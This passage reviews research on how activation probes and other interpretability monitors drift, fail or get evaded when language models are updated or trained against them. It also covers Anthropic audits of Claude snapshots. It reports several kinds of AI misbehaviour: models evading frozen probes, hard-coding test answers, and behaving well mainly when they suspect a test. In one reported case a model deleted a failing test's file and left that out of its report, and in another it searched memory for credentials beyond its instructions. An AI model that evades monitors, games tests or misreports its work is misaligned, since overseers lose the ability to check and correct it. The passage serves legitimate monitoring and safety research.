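Shire and Kim describe two anonymous submissions from October 2026 that help connect these results. *The Base Case* tested frozen probes across the post-training of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, with a threshold set to give 5 per cent false positives. *Fighting the Drift* tracked probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and compared them with probes refitted at each stage.

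| Study | Updates | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantization and small adapters | AUROC | Little change after quantization, large drops in 43 to 54% of results after fine-tuning |
| Shire and Kim | Public releases and post-training steps | False positives at the old threshold | Large changes in 11 of 18 results, with AUROC nearly constant |
| Tsatsos | Distillation and chat training | AUROC | Almost no loss, despite rotation |
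| *The Base Case* | Post-training and later fine-tuning | Ranking, and false positives at the old threshold | Ranking preserved, threshold drifts |
| *Fighting the Drift* | SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning | AUROC and detection at 1% false positives, against a refitted probe | Most of the gap appears after SFT |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from using different measures. An update changes each prompt's score by w·Δ, where w is the probe's weight vector and Δ is the change in the prompt's activations. If this change is large on average for harmless prompts, the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. AUROC falls only if the change differs enough between prompts to reorder their scores. A probe can therefore keep its AUROC on an updated model while raising 15 times as many false alarms at the old threshold.

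Duan found large losses of AUROC, while the others did not. The measure cannot explain this difference, but the choice of layer probably explains some of it. Duan counted results from all six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results used the layer that had worked best on the older model. At other layers, they saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. A developer would normally deploy a monitor on the best layer, so Duan's percentages may overstate how often a well-chosen monitor degrades.

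The probes also read different tokens. Duan used the last token of the prompt, Tsatsos averaged the last eight, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. Laubrock found that post-training changes activations much more at the last token than at the tokens of the text being judged, so a probe on the last token should go out of date sooner. Averaging may also smooth out small local changes. Duan's probes had fewer training examples than Shire and Kim's (at most 700, compared with 3,200), and two of Duan's four monitors were built to detect something other than harmful requests.

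Shire and Kim trained their own LoRA adapters on a Mistral model and found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They also cite another experiment that found average losses of 0.051 to 0.097 for ordinary probes on fine-tuned Qwen models. Some of the difference between these results remains unexplained because they could not separate the effects of the model, data, task and amount of training. A developer would be unwise to take any one of these figures as the expected loss for a new update.

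The studies agree more closely on when the damage happens. Both anonymous submissions found the largest changes between the base model and the post-trained one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) likewise found that its probes' accuracy on OLMo 2 rose from 0.79 to 0.95 at supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference training and reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the activations of the available ones had barely changed from the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. These were public checkpoints of small models, though, and frontier developers may run reinforcement learning for far longer.

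### Predicting which monitors will fail

A developer with hundreds of monitors and frequent updates may not be able to test every combination at once. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in AUROC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model. These included the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model, and how far apart the two classes were in that model's activations.

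To see whether the predictions generalised, Duan left out one family of updates at a time, such as QLoRA, and predicted its results from the others. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of group averages. When Duan instead left out one of the two language models, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so there is little evidence that the method works on a new model. Duan recommends it only for deciding which monitors to retest first. The method also predicts changes in ranking, so it would not have identified the monitors in Shire and Kim's experiments.

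General measures of how much a model has changed are poor substitutes for testing the monitor itself. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard similarity score for activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate tripled. In Tsatsos's experiment, the angle between old and new directions did not predict accuracy either.

An old probe's reliability on an updated model depends on whether the activations move along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral base model for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data, then measured the average shift in activations on harmless prompts, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. The shift was 29 units after general training and 51 after safety training, almost all of it at right angles to the probe's direction. The part along that direction was about 0.04 units after general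 training and about 2 after safety training, towards the harmful side. At the worst layer, the probe flagged 21 times the intended share of harmless prompts on the safety-trained model and 1.6 times the intended share on the other.

The false-positive rates were furthest from their target after 25 steps of fine-tuning and somewhat closer after 100 and 400. Each dataset had only one training run, so this pattern may not repeat, but it gives developers no reason to exempt short fine-tunes from testing.

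Once the updated weights exist, the developer can estimate the new false-positive rate without any labelled harmful prompts. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the new model, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the old probe's scores, and finds how much of a normal distribution lies above the old threshold T:

estimated rate = P(Z > (T − μ)/σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. If T is 2.33, μ has risen from 0 to 0.5 and σ from 1 to 1.2, the threshold is now 1.53 standard deviations above the mean and the estimated rate is about 6 per cent.

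Shire and Kim raised an alarm if this estimate had at least doubled or halved. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check caught 92 per cent of the cases where the true rate had changed that much and passed 90 per cent of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2 per cent. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold worked about as well as the estimate, catching 94 per cent and passing 89 per cent. Either the estimate or the count requires little more than running the stored prompts once, so a developer who has the new weights has little reason to rely on a prediction.

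### Realigning the activations

If a probe is out of date because the representation has drifted, a developer can try to undo the drift by running the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints and fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations, h(new), as closely as possible to the old ones, h(old). The developer then applies the old probe to A·h(new).

Duan tried this on 216 combinations, and it worked on all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair had only to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the repaired probes scored about as well as they had before the updates. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting A, the probes got worse, so the repair depended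 on a real correspondence between the two models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a similar map restored the probes in all nine cases, including ones that had fallen to chance.

Realignment is less reliable for the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting A in 27 cases, including nine of their own fine-tunes. With ridge regression, which allows any matrix but penalises large entries, the false-positive rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections, it was wrong by that much in 13. The ranking had not needed repair in these experiments. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the Drift* also found that realigned probes could remain worse than refitted ones, and sometimes did worse than the unrepaired probe.

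In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) moved probes between different models and found that a closer match between the activations does not guarantee a better monitor. The map between the models' activations is fitted to reduce error over all directions, but the monitor depends on the map's accuracy along only one.

### Resetting the threshold

When only the threshold is wrong, the developer can keep the probe and choose a new threshold from the updated model's scores on harmless prompts. In the worked example, every score had risen by 1.3, so the new threshold is 3.63, and the monitor again flags 1 per cent of harmless requests and catches 95 per cent of harmful ones.

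In nine of Shire and Kim's results, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection did not always recover fully. After Mistral's chat training, the reset monitor caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 40 per cent before the update, and 63 per cent on the other, down from 71. A developer who checks only harmless prompts would not see this loss. Resetting the threshold cannot help a probe that no longer scores the cases it should flag above the others, such as Duan's privacy probes.

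The reset also depends on having enough harmless prompts from the right population. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting the threshold on 100 harmless prompts, with a target false-positive rate of 5 per cent, gave rates of 4 to 9 per cent on new prompts. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that the rate returned to its target only when the prompts came from the population the developer had originally used to validate the threshold. If the coding update brings the assistant new users who ask about network security, the stored prompts may no longer represent its harmless traffic.

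Using live traffic instead avoids this problem but can weaken the monitor when misuse increases. Suppose the developer sets the new threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of all requests as before. If harmful requests have become more common, they take up more of that share and push the threshold up. When Shire and Kim raised the proportion of harmful prompts from 1 to 5 per cent, the reset monitors caught only 21 to 23 per cent of them on one dataset and about 32 per cent on the other.

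These checks and repairs are designed for accidental drift. Someone who controls an update could tamper with it so that a monitor fails without triggering the checks.

### Building a monitor that moves with the model

Another approach is to describe activations in a way that an update is less likely to change. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of 300 to 600 example prompts, called anchors. They describe each new input by the angles between its activation vector and those of the anchors, and train the probe on these angles. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and recalculates the angles. If training has rotated all the activations together, the angles stay the same and so do the probe's scores. The method does not remove every kind of drift, because adding the same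 vector to every activation does change the angles.

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles. The number of angles depends only on the number of anchors, so the same probe can run on models of different sizes. This could help a developer who has distilled an audited model into a smaller one, because the smaller model has no matching layer to use for realignment or resetting.

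The anchored probes were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on the model they were trained on, with an AUROC of 0.949 versus 0.965 on one safety dataset. They held up better than ordinary probes when the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusal data. Their AUROC averaged 0.864 on the same dataset when they were moved to a different model. The losses were larger at a fixed false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

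Transfer can also fail with no outward sign, so the developer would need labelled examples from the new model to detect the failure. A transferred probe for predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.79, which shows that the information was present. Anchors would not fix the chat assistant's existing classifier either, because it uses ordinary activations. Its developer would have to train an anchored version before the next update.

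### Refitting the probe

Refitting is the most dependable way to restore a monitor's accuracy, and the other repairs are meant to avoid the work it requires. The developer collects labelled examples, runs them through the new model and trains another probe. If the monitor detects harmful requests, the old labels remain valid because the requests have not changed. If it monitors the model's replies, the developer has to generate and label new replies.

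A refitted probe is a new monitor, so the old audit's error rates do not apply to it. Its scores may be on a different scale, so it needs its own threshold. It also needs its own test on examples it was not trained on.

Refitting a probe can also hide a change in how the model uses the information the probe detects. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed an OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a test of recalling information from its prompt fell from 59 to 51 per cent, but refitted probes showed no detectable trend. Auditors who recheck a monitor after further training therefore need to test the assistant's refusals as well.

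## Training that uses the monitor as a target

Ordinary updates put monitors out of date by accident, but a developer can also train a model directly on a monitor's scores. Suppose the chat assistant's developer runs the harmfulness probe on the assistant's replies during the coding update and penalises high scores. Afterwards, the probe flags far fewer replies. The assistant may be writing fewer harmful replies, or the probe may be missing them, because models can learn to evade a detector they are trained against. The developer can't tell which from the number of flags.

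In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Nanda (2026) defends research on such training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. Nanda is unsure whether using the technique in frontier models would do more good than harm, and expects no immediate effect because it would be hard to add to current training systems.

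### Frozen, updated and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, compares three ways to use a probe in training. In each, the researchers sample replies from the current model, score the activations at every token, and adjust a LoRA adapter to lower the scores. A *frozen* probe never changes. A *continuously updated* probe trains a little further after each change to the model, starting from its current weights. In the *retrained* regime, the researchers discard the probe after each change and fit a new one from scratch. For a single linear probe, training minimises

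average over reply tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL,

where z is the probe's score, which is positive for harmful text. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term penalises changes in how the model answers ordinary instructions.

The experiments used two models that complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal mechanism, and an early Mistral 7B chat model that had never had one. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. A developer who watched only the probe would have thought the training had worked. Training with updated probes made the models much less harmful, and retrained probes worked about as well. On a test of lying under pressure, training with one updated linear probe also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47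 to 0.63, and using several raised it to 0.75.

The less harmful models rarely refused outright. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were garbled. An auditor who had traced an assistant's refusals to particular components could not assume that this kind of training had strengthened those components.

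Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. Before training, such probes had an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.89 on Llama. On models trained against a single linear probe, they scored between 0.87 and 0.90 in all three regimes. Even the models that evaded a frozen probe still encoded harmfulness in a way that a new probe could detect. The directions of the probes updated during training rotated by up to 90 degrees, so those probes were in effect new monitors.

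These scores come from the best layer of each model and from text in an existing dataset. They show that the trained model still distinguishes harmful text when it reads it, but not that a probe would catch harmful text the model writes itself. In one harmless dessert recipe, a new probe gave the word "bomb" its highest scores, so some of its accuracy may come from alarming vocabulary.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) reports the same pattern. Training against frozen probes left the outputs largely harmful, while training against updated and retrained probes reduced harmful compliance with a modest loss of general ability. In this paper, a new probe could separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, whereas Libon and colleagues found that some later layers became harder to monitor when probes were retrained. The two set-ups are so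 similar that the papers probably come from the same group, and their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

### How the probe's score reaches the weights

Frozen probes do not always fail as training targets. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why the result depends on how the score enters training. Let s be the probe's score on a reply y, and P(y) the probability that the model writes that reply. The gradient of the average score is

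∇E[s] = E[s ∇log P(y)] + E[∇s].

The term E[s ∇log P(y)] changes how often the model writes each reply. The term E[∇s] changes the activations, so the same reply gets a different score.

Suppose the assistant writes a harmful reply 40 per cent of the time, which the monitor scores 5, and otherwise writes a harmless one, which it scores 0. The average score is 2. Training can halve this average by making the harmful reply half as common, or by lowering that reply's score to 2.5 without making it less common. A developer can remove the direct pressure on the activations by treating the score as a constant when calculating the gradient, but the activations may still drift because the weights are changing.

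Fel and colleagues found that, in models with up to 32 billion parameters, the original probe stayed largely reliable if no gradient passed through its score. They also used probes to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating instead of doing the task. When gradients passed through the score, the cheating stopped, but the original probe became much less accurate. Refitting a linear probe made monitoring work again.

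They then returned to the harmfulness experiments of Libon and colleagues, who had let the gradient pass through the score. This time, they measured a fixed harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the original model and used the result as a reward. The trained model was less harmful than models of equal general ability trained with updated probes, and it was easier to monitor. A "frozen" probe can therefore read either the changing activations of the model in training or those of a copy that never changes.

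Refitting a linear probe does not always recover the information. Fel and colleagues trained an image model while using a standard method to remove linear information about each picture's background at one layer. At that layer, the original probe scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, but a small neural network scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within the next two layers.

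### Probes kept out of training

A developer can train on one probe and keep another aside to measure the result. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tests such held-out probes on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. Before this training, the model wrote toxic replies to 23 per cent of the test prompts. To make the training data, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and a probe chose the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained a model on pairs chosen by an ordinary text classifier. The table gives AUROC for each kind of probe after training.

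| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes did worst on the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on the probes' choices encourages it to keep the features the probes read. But they ran each experiment with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy. With enough data, a refitted probe should do at least as well as an old one, because it could learn the same direction. The score of 0.770 may therefore partly reflect a shortage of toxic replies to learn from.

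They also used supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's score as a penalty and gradients passing through the probe. The penalty reduced the share of toxic replies only from 38 to 35 per cent. The probes used in training scored 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Refitted probes scored 0.957 to 0.973. These results fit the explanation based on gradients, but the differences are small.

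A held-out probe is not necessarily independent of the probe used in training. The probes in this experiment had quite different directions, but they were all trained on the same layer with labels from the same classifier, so they could all miss anything that classifier missed.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to correct or retract its own false claims. Separate held-out monitoring probes found the claims that needed attention, and reward probes scored each attempt using activations from a frozen copy of the original model. After training, the reward probes picked the best of 32 attempts about equally well from the frozen copy's activations and from the trained model's. This result tested only ranking and used a single seed, so it does not show that a fixed threshold would still work.

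At a threshold of 0.7, 85 to 88 per cent of the claims the monitoring probes flagged in the trained model's text were false, and the probes caught 56 to 61 per cent of all false claims. Without its monitoring system, the trained model made only 10 per cent fewer false claims than the original. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation could make the model more likely to evade the probes.

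### When no detector is in the objective

Researchers can attribute a probe's failure to training against it only if they know what the same training does without the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which a model could cheat by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Only some runs included a penalty from a deception detector. With or without the penalty, representational drift could stop the model's activations from triggering the detector on deceptive text.

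The penalty affected only what the models wrote and did not encourage this change in the activations. The paper's theory predicts this for policy-gradient methods, which are reinforcement-learning methods that adjust the probability of each reply. When the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both strong enough, the models reliably stayed honest. The control shows that a detector can become invalid even when it is left out of the training objective.

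A deception probe may fail after such training because it has lost a signal it used to detect, or because the model has learned a kind of cheating that the probe never covered. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas* that supports the second explanation. Probes refitted on the coding tasks still separated cheating from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. The trained model still encoded the difference, but examples of other kinds of deception were a poor guide to it.

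In a clearer example, Libon and colleagues trained probes for dishonesty on cases in which a model had been told to lie. The probes scored 0.99 on new cases of that kind. On the test of lying under pressure, a probe fitted to the original model scored 0.73, and probes fitted after training scored 0.69 and 0.72. An auditor who saw only the later scores might have attributed the weakness to training, although most of it was already there.

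Auditors can separate the two explanations by saving examples of the new behaviour and running them through the old checkpoint. Suppose the assistant has started to hard-code test answers. If the old probe misses the hard-coded answers in the old model too, it never covered that behaviour. If the probe catches them in the old model but misses them in the new one, the activations have changed.

Bottman and Oblomkov also show that a probe's errors can closely follow a model's false answers even when the model is not trained against the probe. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, rewarding it for saying that a statement followed from given rules, even without a valid proof. Ten of the resulting models answered correctly on at most 20 per cent of the statements that did not follow. In these models, a probe fitted before training still ranked statements that followed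 above those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55 to 98 per cent of those that did not follow. In the runs that ended honest, the probe was 91 to 99.6 per cent accurate at the same threshold.

### Choosing checkpoints with a monitor

A developer can also optimise against a monitor without putting it in the loss, by training several models and keeping one that the monitor passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is much safer than training on the monitor's score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs would produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. The test passes 90 models of each kind, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains every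 model until it passes, and misaligned models learn to pass without becoming aligned, a passing model has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

The 50 per cent figure depends on runs being independent and on test results not influencing later runs. Developers usually adjust their methods after a failure, and successive checkpoints from one run are far from independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), a reply to the post, objects to strictly separating training measures from validation measures, because ordinary training objectives already include many things that correlate with alignment. It also points out that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

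Selection also makes the chosen checkpoint's score look better than it should. Suppose 20 checkpoints of the assistant are equally harmful, and the monitor flags an average of 2 per cent of their replies, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points from random variation. The lowest of the 20 results will typically be about 1.4 per cent. If the developer reports that score, the apparent improvement is due entirely to chance. Running the same monitor on new prompts would correct this error, but it would not help if the developer had selected a checkpoint in which the monitor misses more harmful replies. Auditors therefore also need a held-out monitor or a direct check of the replies.

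### What an auditor needs to know about the training

An auditor cannot tell from the final weights alone which internal measures influenced the model, so the developer has to record them all, including those used to choose preference pairs, filter training data, stop a run or select a checkpoint. The statement "We did not train on the probe" could be true in the sense that the probe was not part of the loss function, even if the developer discarded 19 checkpoints because of their probe scores.

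For each measure in the training objective, the auditor needs to know whether gradients passed through its score, whether the developer applied it to the model being trained or to a frozen copy, and how often the developer updated the measure. For each measure used in selection, the auditor needs the number of candidates and the results for those the developer rejected. The record should also cover closely related measures, such as probes with the same labels or at the same layer, because a monitor the developer calls "held out" may fail in the same cases as the probe used in training.

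If the assistant's developer has penalised high scores from the harmfulness probe, the auditor should not accept a lower flag rate from that probe as evidence of safer behaviour. People or an independent classifier would have to label a sample of the new replies, including many that the probe did not flag. The auditor could then use those labels to test the old probe at its deployed threshold and to fit a new probe.

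## Developers' audits of frontier models across training snapshots

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models that outside researchers could retrain and inspect. Frontier developers can examine much larger models at any saved checkpoint, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first included mechanistic interpretability in a system card in September 2025. It calls its checkpoints *snapshots*, and the snapshot its researchers examined was often not the one it released.

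### Comparing two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and used it on others, after checking that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed stable. They ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much they had changed.

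Four of the sets were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased the most on two of these sets and ranked third and fifth on the other two. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also increased. On one set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

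The features hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but most of the features at the top of the list represented the format of a conversation. An auditor who compared the snapshots only on ordinary chat could easily have missed the features related to tests.

Two features linked to misaligned AI characters became less active on the honeypots. The comparison therefore suggested that the final model behaved better both because training had suppressed bad characters and because the model had become more likely to treat the scenarios as fake.

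The researchers also compared the models' outputs with *logit-difference amplification*. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The method exaggerates whatever training changed:

amplified logit = new logit + α(new logit − old logit).

Setting α = −1 gives the old model, α = 0 gives the new one, and α = 1 doubles the new model's difference from the old one. Suppose the next word must be "test" or "report", and the logit for "test" is 3 lower than for "report" in the old model and 1 lower in the new one. The old model produces "test" about 5 per cent of the time and the new model 27 per cent. With α = 1, the logit for "test" is 1 higher than for "report", and the probability of "test" rises to 73 per cent. Auditors can therefore find a rare new behaviour with far fewer samples.

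Anthropic applied this method to Sonnet 4.5 and two older models: the early snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4, the previous release. The amplified model's responses more often included a remark that a honeypot was a test, and the remark often came earlier. The responses were also blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against flattery. The method needs no dictionary, so auditors don't have to check whether old features fit the new weights. But it cannot reveal a problem that both models share equally, or an internal change that has not yet affected the outputs.

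### Suppressing the features for a test

To find out whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions related to testing or fiction. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without steering, the final model mentioned being tested in more than 80 per cent of its responses to 100 honeypot prompts and did not take a misaligned action in any of them.

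Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing several of them also led to misaligned actions, at a rate of 8 or 9 per cent for the most effective directions and mostly 0 to 5 per cent for the rest. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced the remarks by less and led to no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. Even the highest rate of misaligned actions was below the roughly 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

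The figure of 8 or 9 per cent is the largest of 14 results, so it overstates the typical effect. The researchers also chose the steering strength by trial and error, to get large effects without making the responses incoherent. The effect also depended on the scenario. Suppression produced at most a few misaligned actions on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and none on prompts about financial crime.

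Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, which mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved even without steering. Suppressing almost any of the directions stopped it from mentioning tests altogether, and misaligned actions increased much more than in the final model, in some cases to above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains part of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in ways that did not depend on it.

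These directions still helped to prevent misconduct in the released model, but less than in the earlier snapshot. An auditor who had tested only the earlier snapshot could have correctly reported that the directions helped, but would have overstated how much the released model depended on them.

The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering, using ten responses to each of the 100 prompts. They could run this check only on the earlier snapshot because, after further training, the final model that Anthropic released gave too few responses that did not mention a test. Among the earlier snapshot's responses that did not mention one, the features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

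### When a feature keeps its label but changes its effect

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) has a more general finding on whether causal claims persist. Early versions of the model had sometimes taken reckless actions to finish a task, such as searching a running program's memory for login credentials. The researchers wanted to know how post-training had contributed to this behavior.

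The researchers collected transcripts of such behaviour, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue it. Post-training had increased cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's instructions, and had modestly reduced deception and destructive actions. The researchers tried to explain these changes by looking at features, but found that the features' causal effects "often changed over the course of post-training". They found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activation had shifted.

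A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, but its effect depends on what later layers do with it. If further training changes those layers, the effect can change while the label still fits. This is a serious problem for old audits, and a re-audit that confirms only the label would miss it.

Suppose the chat assistant has a feature for risky code. Its average activation is 2, and each unit raises the chance of a dangerous action by 4 percentage points, so it contributes 8 points. After the coding update, its activation is 3. An auditor who assumes that the effect has stayed the same would estimate a contribution of 12 points. But if each unit now lowers the chance by 1 point, the contribution is −3. The total change has two parts:

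change in contribution = old effect × change in activation + new activation × change in effect.

Here, the result is 4 × 1 + 3 × (−5) = −11 points. A monitor that tracks only the activation would indicate more danger even though the feature had begun to prevent the action. The reverse error, in which a feature stays just as active after it has stopped triggering refusals, would be worse.

The effect of a real feature may depend on how strongly researchers steer it. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for credentials, and researchers steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in both directions. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model went back to ordinary ways of doing the task. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and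 a larger one led to refusals.

Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. If so, training that only raises a feature's usual activation could reverse the effect of increasing it further, even if later layers respond to the feature as before. Auditors who measure the effect at only one steering strength could miss this reversal or mistake it for a change in the circuit.

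The card does not report how many features "often" refers to or how large the changes were. Some of the changes could be noise from the steering experiments. Steering also has less room to reduce a behaviour that has become rare, so its effect can shrink even if the mechanism is the same. Still, the finding fits the evidence from small models, in which Bayazit and colleagues saw grammar features gain and lose importance and Laubrock saw models use unchanged representations differently.

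In some cases, the researchers learned more from the training data than from the features. They searched the data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had directly reinforced similar actions.

### Descriptions from an activation verbalizer

The Mythos Preview researchers also used an *activation verbalizer*, a language model that receives the activations at one token and describes them in words. They trained it from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The verbalizer is part of a method that Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes as training Claude to explain its own activations. An autoencoder learns to rebuild its input from a compressed form, which here is a short text.

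A verbalizer's descriptions can include concepts that nobody listed in advance. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and left this out of its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to graders at about 10 per cent of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", although the model never wrote anything about grading. The SAE showed no feature for graders. Anthropic thinks the SAE's dictionary may have been too small to contain one.

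Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that researchers could not measure the model's awareness of graders with their sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but found signs of it with both a verbalizer and linear probes. An auditor who relied only on the SAEs might have wrongly reported that the model had no representation of this awareness.

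Verbalizers can also produce false details, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears at several tokens than to a single description. This does not rule out errors when a verbalizer is used on a later snapshot, because it can write fluent descriptions of activations it no longer interprets correctly, and the text may not reveal the mistake. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers checked their dictionary on other snapshots, but the description of methods for Mythos Preview includes no such check for its verbalizer. Auditors could run one by giving each snapshot texts on known subjects and counting how often the descriptions name the right subject.

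Different tools can also give different results for the same model. On Mythos Preview, a probe for awareness of being tested was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. On Mythos 5, the correlations among probes, the verbalizer, and the model's own ratings of how likely a transcript was to be a test were all positive but small. So auditors need to use the same tool before and after an update, as with circuit searches.

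### Monitoring a model during training

Developers can reduce the gap between audits by monitoring the model's internals while they train it. For Mythos Preview, researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. Claude grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

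In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, so monitoring had revealed a problem with the training task as well as with the model.

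Researchers monitored Mythos 5 more thoroughly, running probes on every reinforcement learning transcript for most of post-training. This would have given them readings from between the snapshots that a later audit might compare. But the probes can also go out of date if training shifts their scores relative to the cut-off.

Anthropic never used feature activations or probe scores as a direct training signal for either model, but it sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitors had found. Even these fixes could make a monitor look better than it is, because developers fix the problems it detects and leave the ones it misses.

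### The gap between the audited and released snapshots

Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview's internals on "a variety of different early versions" and warns that the behaviour described may not represent the final model. The evaluations in the Mythos 5 card used the final snapshot by default, but the study of grader awareness used another version. Anthropic says the differences between the versions could have led to significantly different results.

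Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, has a larger gap. All the activations in its white-box section come from an early snapshot. The table shows which versions of each model the researchers examined in the main internal analyses.

| Model | Analysis | Version examined |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Changes in feature activations | Early post-training snapshot and final model |
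| Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressing awareness of tests in honeypots | Final model, repeated on an earlier snapshot |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Predicting behaviour from features without steering | Earlier snapshot only |
| Mythos Preview | Steering experiments on destructive actions | Earlier version |
| Mythos Preview | Suppressing awareness of tests | Earlier version |
| Mythos 5 | Awareness of graders | A different version from the final model |
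| Mythos 5 | Measuring and suppressing awareness of tests | Final model |
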